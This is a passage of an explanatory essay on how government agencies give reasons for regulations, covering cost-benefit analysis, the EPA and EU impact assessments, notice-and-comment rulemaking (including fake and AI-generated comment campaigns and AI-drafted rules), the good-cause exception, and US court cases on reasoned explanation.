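Defenders reply that officials who don't use numbers make the same choices, only less visibly. An official who rejects the filters as "disproportionate" has also put a price on 14 lives a year, but nobody can find out what it is. Once the agency publishes its discount rate, a critic can show that the conclusion reverses at 6.6 percent and ask why the agency chose 7. Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* similarly describes cost-benefit analysis as a tool for the public to hold the government accountable.

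I think the defenders are right about choices that appear in the statement, as long as someone competent reads it. Their reply works less well for choices an office made years earlier in general guidance, such as Circular A-4, and for effects an agency leaves out of the calculation.

### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

On January 15, 2026, the EPA published a final rule on emissions from combustion turbines, which generate electricity from gas. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency announced in the preamble that it would stop putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5) while it looked for better methods. It would still estimate the tonnes of pollution avoided.

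The EPA issued a *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) with the proposed rule in November 2024, but an *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) with the final rule. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, explains that an economic impact analysis is much the same document but leaves out the benefits. The 2024 analysis had estimated the proposed rule's benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*.

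The EPA's stated reason was that its old estimates gave "a false sense of precision". A spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that declining to monetise an effect is different from ignoring it, and the agency promised to resume monetising once its models were good enough. The complaint about precision has some merit. When the EPA tightened the national limit for fine particles in 2024, its press release said that each dollar spent could bring "as much as $77" in health benefits, and people tend to remember such figures without the qualifier.

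But the usual remedy for false precision is to publish a range, and Resources for the Future points out that the EPA had done so for decades, using methods that several scientific panels had reviewed. The institute's most damaging observation is that costs are uncertain too, yet the 2026 analysis covers that uncertainty in six lines, says its costs may be overestimates, and still reports them in dollars. A reader who compares a cost in dollars with a benefit in tonnes will probably give more weight to the dollars. If the foundry statement left out its $140 million a year in the same way, the only dollar figure left would be a loss of $1 billion.

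The agency also questioned whether cleaner air brings measurable benefits where the air already meets the national limit. It had acknowledged in 2024 that the evidence is less certain at very low concentrations, but it had also said that studies continued to find no safe threshold. Uncertainty about the size of a benefit is a poor reason to leave it out.

The final rule was weaker than the proposal. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* reports that the final rule requires the more effective catalytic controls only on large new turbines that run much of the time, and that the EPA expects it to cut emissions by significantly less than the proposal would have. The missing figure would have shown how much health the public was giving up for the savings, but this doesn't prove that the agency removed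 it to hide that loss.

This case offers support to both sides of the argument about hidden values. Outside economists could answer the EPA point by point, citing its page numbers, because the agency had to write down what it was doing and why. Their answer did not bring the figures back. No open debate about the worth of a life replaced the numbers, and the judgement that other things mattered more became harder to see.

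The 2024 soot limit shows a different weakness. By law the EPA must set such limits to protect health, without regard to cost, so the $77 figure could not have been its legal ground. Resources for the Future says that this is true of many rules, and that the estimates serve as public justification instead. Citizens may then be arguing about a reason the agency was not allowed to act on. Under President Trump, the EPA asked a federal court to strike down the 2024 limit, arguing in part that its former leaders had failed to consider the costs to business. The judges unanimously refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*).

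### Three European proposals without assessments

The European Commission went further and published three sets of proposals with no impact assessment at all. The first, in November 2023, dealt with migrant smuggling. The second, in March 2024, loosened environmental conditions on farm subsidies after farmers protested across Europe. The third, in February 2025, cut back companies' duties to check their supply chains for harm to people and the environment. Civil society groups complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

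The Commission's own rules require an impact assessment for proposals with significant effects, but allow exceptions for "political urgency", which they do not define. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) describes her request to see how officials had decided that proposals on smuggling, farming and supply chains were urgent. For smuggling and farming, the Commission could produce no written record of a decision to skip the assessment. For supply chains, it had an email from a senior official that gave no reason. In one of the two smuggling proposals, the Commission told the public only that there would exceptionally be no assessment.

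When the Commission skips an assessment, it is supposed to publish a shorter document with its evidence within three months. It published the one on farming more than nine months after the proposal, when the law had been in place for seven months. It had deliberately consulted only the four main farming organisations, saying it already knew what environmental groups thought. The Commission also argued that the protests might have escalated, and that Parliament and the Council had confirmed the urgency by passing the law almost unchanged within two months.

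The protests were a plausible reason for haste, but they did not justify withholding the evidence until after the vote. The speed of the vote is weak proof of urgency, because the legislators had no assessment that might have slowed them down. Anjinho found maladministration. She observed that under the Commission's interpretation, its political leaders could declare any situation urgent, and that a priority is not the same as an emergency.

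In April 2026 the European Commission answered with a general reform, *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). It promises to record and explain every exemption, and to assess urgent proposals too where feasible. In a letter to critics, the European Commission (2026) insisted that it intends to prepare more impact assessments, not fewer. They will be narrower, however, and "political context creating a need for urgent action" is now an official criterion of urgency. The legal scholar Alberto Alemanno objects in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board will review whatever evidence the Commission produces, but not whether the urgency was real. This seems to me the main gap in the reform, because a duty to give reasons is worth little if the body that owes them can exempt itself without anyone checking whether the exemption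 was justified.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the three cases on June 23. Anjinho, the Ombudsman, welcomed the Commission's promises but doubted that they were specific enough, and said she would watch how it kept them. She cannot annul a law or withdraw a proposal.

The European cases support the case for impact statements. Omitting the assessment made the choice between farmers' paperwork and the condition of their land no more visible to the public, and it left critics with no estimate to attack. Parliament evidently wanted assessments, since it had substitutes prepared for the smuggling proposals. But according to the Commission, Parliament has stopped assessing the effects of its own major amendments, and the Council has never done so.

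## Notice-and-comment rulemaking

An American agency that publishes an impact analysis with a proposed rule usually has to invite criticism of both. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes the proposal, accepts comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones when it issues the final rule. Agencies issued 2,441 regulations in 2025, while Congress passed 68 laws, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*.

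### One food safety rule

In January 2011 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to write safety rules for growing and harvesting fruit and vegetables, and gave it a year to propose them. According to Farber and O'Connell's *The Lost World of Administrative Law* (2014), FDA staff held hundreds of meetings with farmers, researchers, state officials and consumer groups, and finished their drafts before the deadline. They then had to send the drafts to OIRA, the White House office that reviews rules. OIRA was supposed to take no more than 120 days, but it took a year and removed some testing and monitoring requirements.

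The public procedure began in January 2013, when the FDA published its proposal. The Act requires a proposal to state the agency's legal authority and the substance of the rule, and courts expect the agency to disclose the main data it relied on. The FDA described past outbreaks of illness from contaminated produce. Its proposed requirements included limits on bacteria in irrigation water and a nine-month wait between spreading raw manure on a field and harvesting from it.

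Agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days for comments. The FDA extended its deadline several times, into November. Organic growers, who depend on manure, pointed out that federal organic standards already required a wait of 90 or 120 days, and that a nine-month wait would make many of them lose a growing season. FDA staff sorted the comments by subject so that one reply could answer everyone who had made the same point. In September 2014 the agency published a revised proposal without the nine-month wait, saying it needed more research on the risk, and took comments again.

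The FDA issued the final rule in November 2015, on a timetable it had agreed to after a consumer group sued it for missing its deadlines. The Act requires a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but the FDA's document filled more than 200 pages of the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Most of it was numbered comments with the agency's responses. Even so, in 2024 the agency replaced the rule's tests for irrigation water, which growers had found too complicated.

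Before the rule was final, Farber and O'Connell argued that the year at the White House had mattered more than anything in the public procedure, and that courts had no oversight of it. They have a point about the testing requirements. But the growers used the public procedure to get rid of the nine-month wait, and anyone can look up what they argued and how the FDA replied.

### Why this is more than a consultation

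An American agency may keep its original plan after consulting the public, but it has to explain why the objections did not change its mind. A government can otherwise consult the public without giving such an explanation. Dudley and Hay (2025) write in *No Comment* that the agency must justify the final rule on a record that considers relevant comments. If the agency ignores a serious objection, a court may annul the rule.

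The agency must respond only to significant comments, roughly those that would give it a reason to change the rule if they were correct. It can ignore a letter saying that the writer loves farmers' markets, but it must answer one showing that the proposed waiting period for manure is more than twice as long as the one in the organic standards, even if only one person sends it. Legally, a comment's content therefore matters much more than the number of people who agree with it.

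Notice and comment is a demanding form of accountability because an agency writing a rule has to discuss the arguments its critics raise, whereas the Federal Reserve chooses which arguments to discuss in its published minutes.

### Who comments, and whose comments count

Anyone may comment, but regulated companies do so far more than others. David Arkush's essay on making agencies more democratic cites a Senate committee's 1977 study of seven agencies. At the Federal Power Commission, no public interest group took part in three quarters of the proceedings studied, although these proceedings clearly affected consumers. In the rest, industry representatives outnumbered public interest representatives by at least 4 to 1 and by as much as 12 to 1.

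Taking part more often does not prove influence. To measure influence, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared what commenters asked for with how agencies changed their proposals, using more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew with their share of the comments. The rules attracted fewer than 60 comments each on average, so the result applies best to obscure rules, which most rules are. The result also doesn't show that the agencies gave in to pressure. A railway company knows what a new brake costs, and an agency that corrects its estimate after hearing from the company is using the procedure as intended. The worry is that nobody with equal knowledge was there to question the company's figure.

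The same pattern appears outside the public comments. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that went through White House review, where groups can lobby in person. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

Prominent rules get more attention, and agencies change some of them in response to comments. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, and significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy.

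Ordinary citizens are most likely to comment through a campaign, in which an organisation writes a letter and its supporters send thousands of copies. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla and colleagues (2019) studied more than 1,000 such campaigns in EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2016. The agency often acknowledged the campaigns, though less often than it did other comments, and they had little effect on the substance of its rules. This is partly by design, because 50,000 copies of a letter contain one argument, but it also means that the easiest way for citizens to take part is among the least effective.

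Campaigns might still help indirectly, if they persuaded members of Congress to pressure an agency. Devin Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* finds that lobbying coalitions do better when they mobilise more legislators, but that legislators side disproportionately with coalitions led by business, while public interest coalitions run most of the campaigns. Maraam Dwidar's research, described in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, is more encouraging for small groups. She finds that agencies change rules especially in response to coalitions of different kinds of organisation, which suggests that a tenants' union might do better by writing jointly with a hospital and a builder than by collecting more signatures. Holm and Goodwin (2025), of the Center for Progressive Reform, suggest technical assistance and ways for the public to take part beyond notice and comment.

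Final rules differ a great deal from proposals, whatever causes the changes. Andrew Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, used software to extract every sentence that says what someone must, must not or may do from 954 proposed rules and their final versions. Only 32 percent of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared, agencies modified roughly 2,050, and the final rules contained some 6,700 with no counterpart in the proposal. The survival rate was 57 percent for Treasury rules and 19 percent for Interior Department rules.

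Leahey's numbers cannot show that comments caused the changes, since lawyers, ministers and the White House also revise drafts. The software may also count an obligation as removed when the agency only reworded it heavily. The 6,700 additions are still troubling, because nobody can comment on a requirement that first appears in the final rule.

### Does the duty to answer slow rules down?

Many American legal scholars believe that rulemaking has "ossified". They argue that since the 1970s courts have demanded fuller answers to comments, presidents have added White House review, and Congress has required more studies. Because agencies must prepare for every objection, they say, agencies take years over each rule and write fewer of them. The duty to give reasons may therefore lead agencies to make more decisions without giving reasons, by issuing guidance instead of rules. Guidance is a document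 explaining how an agency reads the law or plans to enforce it, and it needs no comment period. It does not formally bind anyone, but a firm that depends on the agency's approval will usually follow it.

Thomas McGarity's 1992 article made the argument famous. The best-known case is car safety. Mashaw and David Harfst found that the federal road safety agency, after losing in court in the 1970s, largely stopped writing new standards and ordered recalls of defective cars instead. Recalls were easier to defend before judges but did less to prevent deaths.

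One agency's retreat does not show that the whole government has slowed down. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) collected every notice-and-comment rule that the Interior Department's agencies proposed or issued between 1950 and 1990. They compared the years up to 1975, before ossification supposedly set in, with the years after. If the theory were right, the later period should have had fewer rules, more abandoned proposals and longer delays. They called the evidence of a serious or widespread problem "mixed at best". Agencies in the later period still issued historically large numbers of rules, and issued them relatively quickly. Their earlier study of agencies across the government, from the 1980s to 2006, also found no strong evidence of ossification.

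Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objecting mainly that most rules are minor and uncontroversial, so counting them all hides what happens to the few that matter. This seems right. The Interior Department opens and closes hunting seasons by regulation, and a hundred such rules are no evidence of how long it takes to limit a dangerous chemical. But Pierce's reply also narrows the ossification claim from a general breakdown to a delay in contested, expensive rules, where a long argument is most likely to be worth the time.

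The evidence that agencies use guidance to avoid public comment is also weaker than the theory suggests. Connor Raso's 2010 study found that agencies did not commonly do this. The food safety rule shows how hard it is to blame delay on any one cause. The rule took almost five years from statute to final text. OIRA accounted for one of those years, and reading and answering two rounds of comments took up much of the rest. But without the first round, the FDA would have issued a manure rule that it soon decided it could not support.

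### Millions of comments, many of them false

Sending a comment online takes little effort, and some proposed rules now attract millions of comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received more than 22 million comments. One person working full time would need about 180 years to read them all at one minute each.

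New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal, through marketing firms that often used people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student sent 7.7 million against repeal, using software that invented names and addresses. The commission had already repealed the rules in December 2017.

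The commission's Republican majority had wanted the repeal before anyone commented, so the fake comments did not decide it. Even if the majority had wanted a count of public opinion, fraud on both sides made the comments unusable for that purpose. The fraud harmed people whose names appeared under views they did not hold, and it damaged the public's confidence that anyone was reading the comments.

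A newer case is more worrying, because the comments may have affected the result. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted on rules to discourage gas appliances by charging fees that started at $100 for furnaces and $50 for water heaters. The agency's staff had worked on the rules for almost two years and estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The board normally gets a handful of comments on an item. It received more than 20,000 opposing these rules, and voted 7 to 5 to reject the rules.

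A public affairs consultant had generated the messages with CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times report that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The agency's security staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. Environmental and health groups have since asked officials to investigate, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*.

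The headline overstates the evidence. Nobody outside the company knows how it used AI, and five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages were false. The consultant says he told residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to object. The board had other reasons to hesitate, including a warning from the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles that he would challenge restrictions on gas appliances in court. Still, people inside the agency believe the emails influenced the vote, and one changed vote would have produced a tie.

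Members of that board are mostly local politicians, for whom 20,000 angry residents matter whatever they wrote. A federal agency is better protected against mass letters, because its legal duty is to answer arguments. Software can group identical form letters, and one reply covers them all. AI weakens this protection. An opponent who wanted to delay a rule would no longer need 20,000 supporters, because AI can write 20,000 different letters, each with its own technical objection, and the agency cannot safely dismiss any of them unread.

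### Agencies that use AI to read and write

Agencies have used AI to sort public comments into categories for years, ProPublica reports. This is sensible and probably the only way to handle a docket as large as the one on net neutrality. But an agency cannot excuse its silence on a serious objection by saying that a program filed it under "general opposition". Sorting errors would be most harmful with unusual comments, such as a single letter from an engineer who has noticed a mistake in the data. An agency could check for these errors by having experts read a random sample of the comments and every long comment the software marked as unimportant.

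The US Department of Transportation plans to go much further and have AI write the rules. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 employees how its version of Google's Gemini could draft them. According to people who were there, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work and staff could do the rest. Gemini produced something resembling a proposed rule on a topic from the audience, although one employee recalled that the regulatory text was missing.

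The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wants to take rules from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues in January, according to notes of the meeting, and he said the department did not need even a very good rule. By then, staff had used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which the department had not yet published. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers. Officials elsewhere in the administration doubted that the department was leading a wider effort, and one called its claims marketing.

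Critics of the plan mostly worry about mistakes, which could injure people if they get into rules on aircraft or gas pipelines. That objection will weaken as the models improve, and overworked officials make mistakes too. The presenter's view of the preamble, where an agency explains its rule, is harder to defend. A staff member remembered him calling most of it "word salad" that Gemini could easily produce. The preamble to the FDA's produce rule let growers see why the agency had changed its mind. If officials choose a policy and a model then writes 200 pages of plausible reasons for it, the reasons may be sound, but they are not evidence that anyone at the agency considered them.

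Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thinks agencies should try these tools, but with considerable scepticism. She told ProPublica that many words do not necessarily make a high-quality decision. Fast drafting would be much less of a problem if the department spent the months it saved reading comments. Zerzan's other remark, that the department is "flooding the zone", suggests that it would use the time to issue more rules, which the same critics would then have to answer in the same 30 to 60 days.

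### Skipping the procedure for good cause

An agency can skip the comment process if it finds "good cause" to think that the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. A 1947 government manual gives the example of plane crash investigators who discover that a safety rule needs changing at once, when more passengers could die during a comment period. Courts have generally treated the exception as one for emergencies. The Act separately exempts several kinds of rule, including those on military and foreign affairs and on government grants and loans.

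Agencies that skip the proposal often issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and invites comments afterwards. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 116 such rules with large economic effects between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. Many concerned the pandemic, when waiting months to set eligibility rules for emergency loans would have made little sense.

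Inviting comments after issuing a rule is a poor substitute for responding to them beforehand. For 64 of the 116 rules, the agency never issued a later final rule in which it could have replied. When agencies did issue one, they nearly always discussed the comments, but by then firms had begun to comply and officials had a policy to defend.

A direct final rule suits uncontroversial matters. The agency announces that the rule will take effect on a certain date unless someone objects, in which case it is supposed to withdraw the rule. In May 2025 the Department of Energy used this method to weaken protections against discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Four of its rules drew more than 70,000 responses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025). By late September the department had withdrawn one and postponed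 the other three.

President Trump tried to widen the good-cause exception on April 9, 2025. The White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* told agencies to look for rules that conflict with ten recent Supreme Court decisions and to repeal, without notice and comment, those that were unlawful on their face. It argued that keeping an unlawful rule is against the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when the law leaves the agency no choice.

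The second point is correct when a court has struck down the rule in question or Congress has cancelled it. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, object that the memorandum lets the agency decide that a rule is unlawful, usually based on a case about something else. An agency that has changed its reading of a statute normally still has options, such as narrowing the rule or phasing it out, and people who have relied on the rule can tell it how each option would affect them. The legal question is not quite settled. In 2026 a federal appeals court excused an agency from explaining a change of position more fully because, on the reading of the law that the judges shared, the agency had no discretion.

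Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies had relied on the memorandum's theory by June 2026. Agencies have skipped comments on other grounds. The Department of Energy repealed a limit on the flow of water from shower heads, and its only stated reason was that the president had told it to. The White House's environmental council withdrew its rules on environmental reviews through an interim rule, which drew more than 108,000 comments. The Environmental Law Institute's *Goodbye, Public Participation?* reports that the council invited comments while stating that they would have no effect on the president's decision.

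It is harder to say whether agencies now skip notice and comment more often. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Access Denied* (2025) examined 591 final rules that six agencies issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025, and found that 182 of them, or 31 percent, had bypassed the process. In a quarter of those cases, the agency gave no reason. The organisation campaigns against the administration's policies, and it did not count an earlier period. GAO's previous report, from 2012, found that agencies had published no proposal for about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules between 2003 and 2010. The two studies used different methods, but a rate of 31 percent is not unprecedented.

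Some of the 182 cases are also less alarming than others. The Department of Transportation accounts for 83, and it includes the Federal Aviation Administration, which regularly issues urgent safety orders for aircraft. The organisation's leading example is a rule that made states track greenhouse gases from traffic on major roads. The department adopted it after nearly 40,000 comments and repealed it in April 2025 without inviting any, but a federal court in Texas had already struck it down in 2024.

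The stronger complaint is about what agencies now use the exception for, and how little courts can do in time. In July 2025 the EPA issued an interim rule giving oil and gas companies longer to meet limits on methane. It said comments were unnecessary because the deadline changes were small. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the extra pollution threatened health and that an approaching deadline is not an emergency. In December, before the court had ruled, the EPA answered the comments it had received since July and issued a final rule. The judges then dismissed the case against the interim rule as moot, without deciding whether the agency had good cause. The companies had already benefited from four months of the delay.

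## How courts test an expert body's reasons

The judges who dismissed the methane case did not have to decide whether the EPA's reasons were sound. Judges who do decide this usually know far less about the subject than the agency does. In June 2024, for example, the Supreme Court blocked an EPA plan to cut nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. The first version of Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion mistakenly called them nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, five times.

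Judges cannot calculate for themselves how much smog a power station in Ohio causes in Pennsylvania, but they can examine the agency's explanation. They can ask whether the agency gave these reasons when it acted, whether the reasons fit the evidence it had, whether they answer the main objections, and whether they are the true ones. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under hard-look review, the demanding version of this test, courts annul decisions whose stated reasons ignore important evidence, objections or alternatives.

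### Reasons that come too late

In the late 1930s the managers of Federal Water Service Corporation, which owned utilities, were reorganising the company under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). While the SEC was considering their plans, the managers bought preferred shares. In 1941 the SEC approved a plan that converted everyone else's preferred shares into shares of the new company, but made the managers surrender theirs for what they had paid plus interest. The SEC did not accuse the managers of cheating anyone, but said this result followed from past court decisions on the duties of people in positions of trust.

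In *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the SEC had relied on past court decisions to find that managers had a duty not to trade in their company's stock during a reorganisation. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the Supreme Court that those decisions imposed no such duty. The SEC might have defended its order by drawing on its own experience of how managers abuse reorganisations, and judges would have been slow to disagree. But the order did not do that, and the Court refused to uphold it on a ground the agency had not used.

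Courts treat other decision-makers more generously than they treat agencies. They uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never mentioned, and an appeal court will affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason. Kevin Stack argues in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that distrust of agency lawyers does not fully explain the difference. Congress gave the decision to the commissioners, and if a court accepts a justification a lawyer thought of during the lawsuit, the commissioners have never exercised the judgement that Congress wanted from them.

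The rule still decides important cases. In 2020 the Supreme Court refused to consider new reasons that the Department of Homeland Security wrote nine months after it decided to end a programme protecting migrants brought to the country as children.

### Seat belts and airbags

The federal road safety agency, which turned to recalls after its defeats in the 1970s, lost a more famous case in 1983. The dispute went back to 1967, when the Department of Transportation required seat belts in all new cars and found that few people wore them. The department then looked for devices that would protect people without their having to do anything. The two options were the airbag and an automatic belt, fixed to the door, that closed around the passenger. In 1977 the agency estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

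The government published about 60 notices imposing, changing, dropping and restoring this requirement. One version let carmakers install a device that stopped the car from starting until everyone had fastened their belts. Drivers disliked the device so much that in 1974 Congress barred the government from requiring it. In 1976 the transportation secretary suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it. Within months his successor restored it, to take effect first for large cars in the 1982 model year, and let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts.

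Ronald Reagan's transportation secretary reopened the question in February 1981, citing the car industry's troubles, and that autumn the agency repealed the requirement. The agency had expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but they now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent. Owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The requirement would cost about $1 billion, and the agency no longer believed it could predict much benefit. Insurance companies challenged the repeal in court.

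In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, Justice White (1983) wrote that an agency's decision is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider or ignored an important part of the problem. The decision is also normally arbitrary if the agency's explanation contradicts the evidence or is so implausible that no difference of expert opinion could account for it.

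All nine justices agreed that the agency had failed to explain why it did not require airbags. If owners were going to detach their belts, the obvious response was to require airbags, which the agency still considered effective. Its statement did not discuss that option. Lawyers defending the repeal told the Court that airbags might not suit small cars and that the public might dislike them. White replied that these were not the agency's reasons, since it had given none. The justices could reach this conclusion by reading what the agency had written, without knowing anything about airbags.

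The justices split 5 to 4 on automatic belts. Surveys had found that 84 percent of people in Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts used them, against 34 percent in Rabbits with ordinary ones. The agency discounted these figures because the buyers were unusual and the cars would not start with the belt undone. White accepted that this was a matter for experts, but he thought the agency had overlooked inertia. A forgetful driver has to do up an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it. Justice William Rehnquist and three others thought the agency had explained itself well enough. They had a point, because the majority had gone beyond noting a gap in the explanation and offered its own theory of how drivers behave, though it left the agency to decide whether the theory was right.

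Rehnquist added that the agency seemed to have changed its mind because the country had elected a new president, and that this was a perfectly reasonable basis for weighing costs and benefits again. Seidenfeld would not let an agency cite politics as its justification in court, because the agency would then no longer have to reveal the trade-offs it was making. In defending the 1981 repeal, for example, the agency could truthfully have said that voters wanted less regulation without telling them how many deaths it expected the repeal to cause.

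### An objection the EPA left unanswered

The smog plan that the Supreme Court blocked in 2024 was issued under a law requiring states to reduce pollution that drifts across their borders. In 2023 the EPA rejected the plans of 21 states, which had proposed no changes, and imposed its own plan on them and on two states that had submitted nothing. It chose pollution controls assuming that all 23 states would adopt them. Courts then suspended the EPA's rejection of 12 states' plans, which removed those states from the EPA's plan.

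Howe, in *Supreme Court blocks EPA's 'Good Neighbor' air pollution rule* (2024), reports that five justices put the plan on hold because the EPA had not explained why the same controls still made sense for fewer states. They thought commenters had raised this problem before the plan was final and the EPA had not properly answered them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the alleged mistake had probably made no difference, because the EPA would have issued the same plan however many states it covered. She added that the Court's order would let upwind states go on polluting their neighbours for years.

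Barrett's objection seems right as a guide to how judges should use this test. In 1981 the car safety agency ignored an alternative that might have saved thousands of lives. If Barrett was correct about the EPA's method, the EPA left out only a passage confirming that the method worked for 11 states as well as for 23. The Court's ruling was also a temporary order, issued before any judge had fully examined the plan.

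### A contrived reason

Courts normally refuse to examine officials' private motives. If an agency's stated reasons are adequate, having political reasons as well does not invalidate its decision. The main exception concerns the American census.

In March 2018 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided that the 2020 census would ask whether each person was a citizen. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau's experts advised against adding the question. They predicted that responses from households with non-citizens would fall by 5.1 percent, and they thought they could get better data from existing government records.

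In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a Supreme Court majority found that Ross had weighed this evidence reasonably. Using records alone, the Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of 35 million people. With a citizenship question on the census, it would have had to estimate it for only 13.8 million. Both methods would produce errors, nobody knew which would produce more, and the law gave the choice to Ross rather than to the Bureau.

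Ross lost anyway, because of more than 12,000 pages of internal documents that the government had agreed to add to the record. They showed that he had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director, who did not know why Ross wanted the question, thought his job was to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request for the data from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross had contacted the attorney general. Commerce officials helped to draft the Justice Department's letter requesting the data, and the Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting it. Chief Justice Roberts and the four liberal justices concluded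 that the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived".

Staszewski's advice to debate justifications rather than motives would not have helped here, because the justification was good enough to survive debate. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never struck down a decision solely for pretext, and that opponents of any policy would now demand officials' files. His fear seems exaggerated, since the test is easy to pass. Ross failed because he gave only one reason and his own documents contradicted it. An official who gives three reasons and believes one of them would probably pass, as would an official who leaves fewer written records that could contradict the stated reason.

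Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* that the pretext ruling is part of a wider change. In his view, the Court increasingly uses this kind of review to stop officials from avoiding political responsibility for their decisions, for example by claiming that the law or another department left them no choice.

### What agencies do after losing

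An agency that loses in court because it explained a policy poorly can defend the same policy with a better explanation, whereas it must give up a policy that a statute forbids. The SEC offered a new explanation after the managers won at the Supreme Court in 1943. It heard no new evidence and reaffirmed its order in February 1945, according to the appeals court's *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, but this time it relied on its own experience of reorganisations. *SEC v. Chenery Corp*, written by Justice Murphy, upheld the order in 1947, so the managers would lose their shares despite their earlier win.

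The EPA also kept its policy. In September 2024 an appeals court refused to throw out the smog plan and instead let the agency respond to the objection (King 2024, *DC Circuit allows EPA to rework 'good neighbor' rule halted by Supreme*). The EPA supplied the missing reason in December, less than three months later, saying that "it would not matter if there were one state or 50 states" (E&E News, *EPA seeks to buttress smog control plan defense*). By then Donald Trump had won the presidential election, and in 2025 his administration was planning to repeal the whole plan (E&E News, *Supreme Court raises bar for future curbs on industrial air pollution*).

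Ross's department ran out of time to try again. SCOTUSblog noted on the day of the ruling that the government could do so, but had told the justices it must finalise the census form by the end of the month. Two weeks later President Trump dropped the citizenship question and told agencies to share their records with the Census Bureau, an approach close to what the Bureau's experts had recommended.

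The car safety case is the best example of a ruling that may have changed a policy. The agency was free to repeal the requirement again with a better explanation, as the manufacturers urged. Instead, in July 1984 a new transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, essentially reinstated it, to take effect in stages between 1986 and 1989. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, she considered requiring airbags in every car, the option that the agency had ignored in 1981. She decided against it, partly because airbags would add $320 to the price of a car, cost $800 to replace and worry people who feared the chemicals that inflate them. But she gave manufacturers extra credit for each car with an airbag during the first years. An appeals court upheld her rule in 1986. The change can't be attributed to the Supreme Court's ruling alone, because a different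 secretary had approved the repeal.

Two older studies roughly show how common each outcome is. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found in 1990 that challengers obtained major changes in about 40 percent of the cases that courts sent back to agencies. William Jordan reported in 2000 that agencies eventually got most of what they wanted for about 80 percent of the rules that the federal appeals court in Washington returned between 1985 and 1995. A defeat over reasons therefore often delays a policy without ending it, though the delay can be decisive when an election or a printing deadline is close.

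### How often agencies lose, and to which judges

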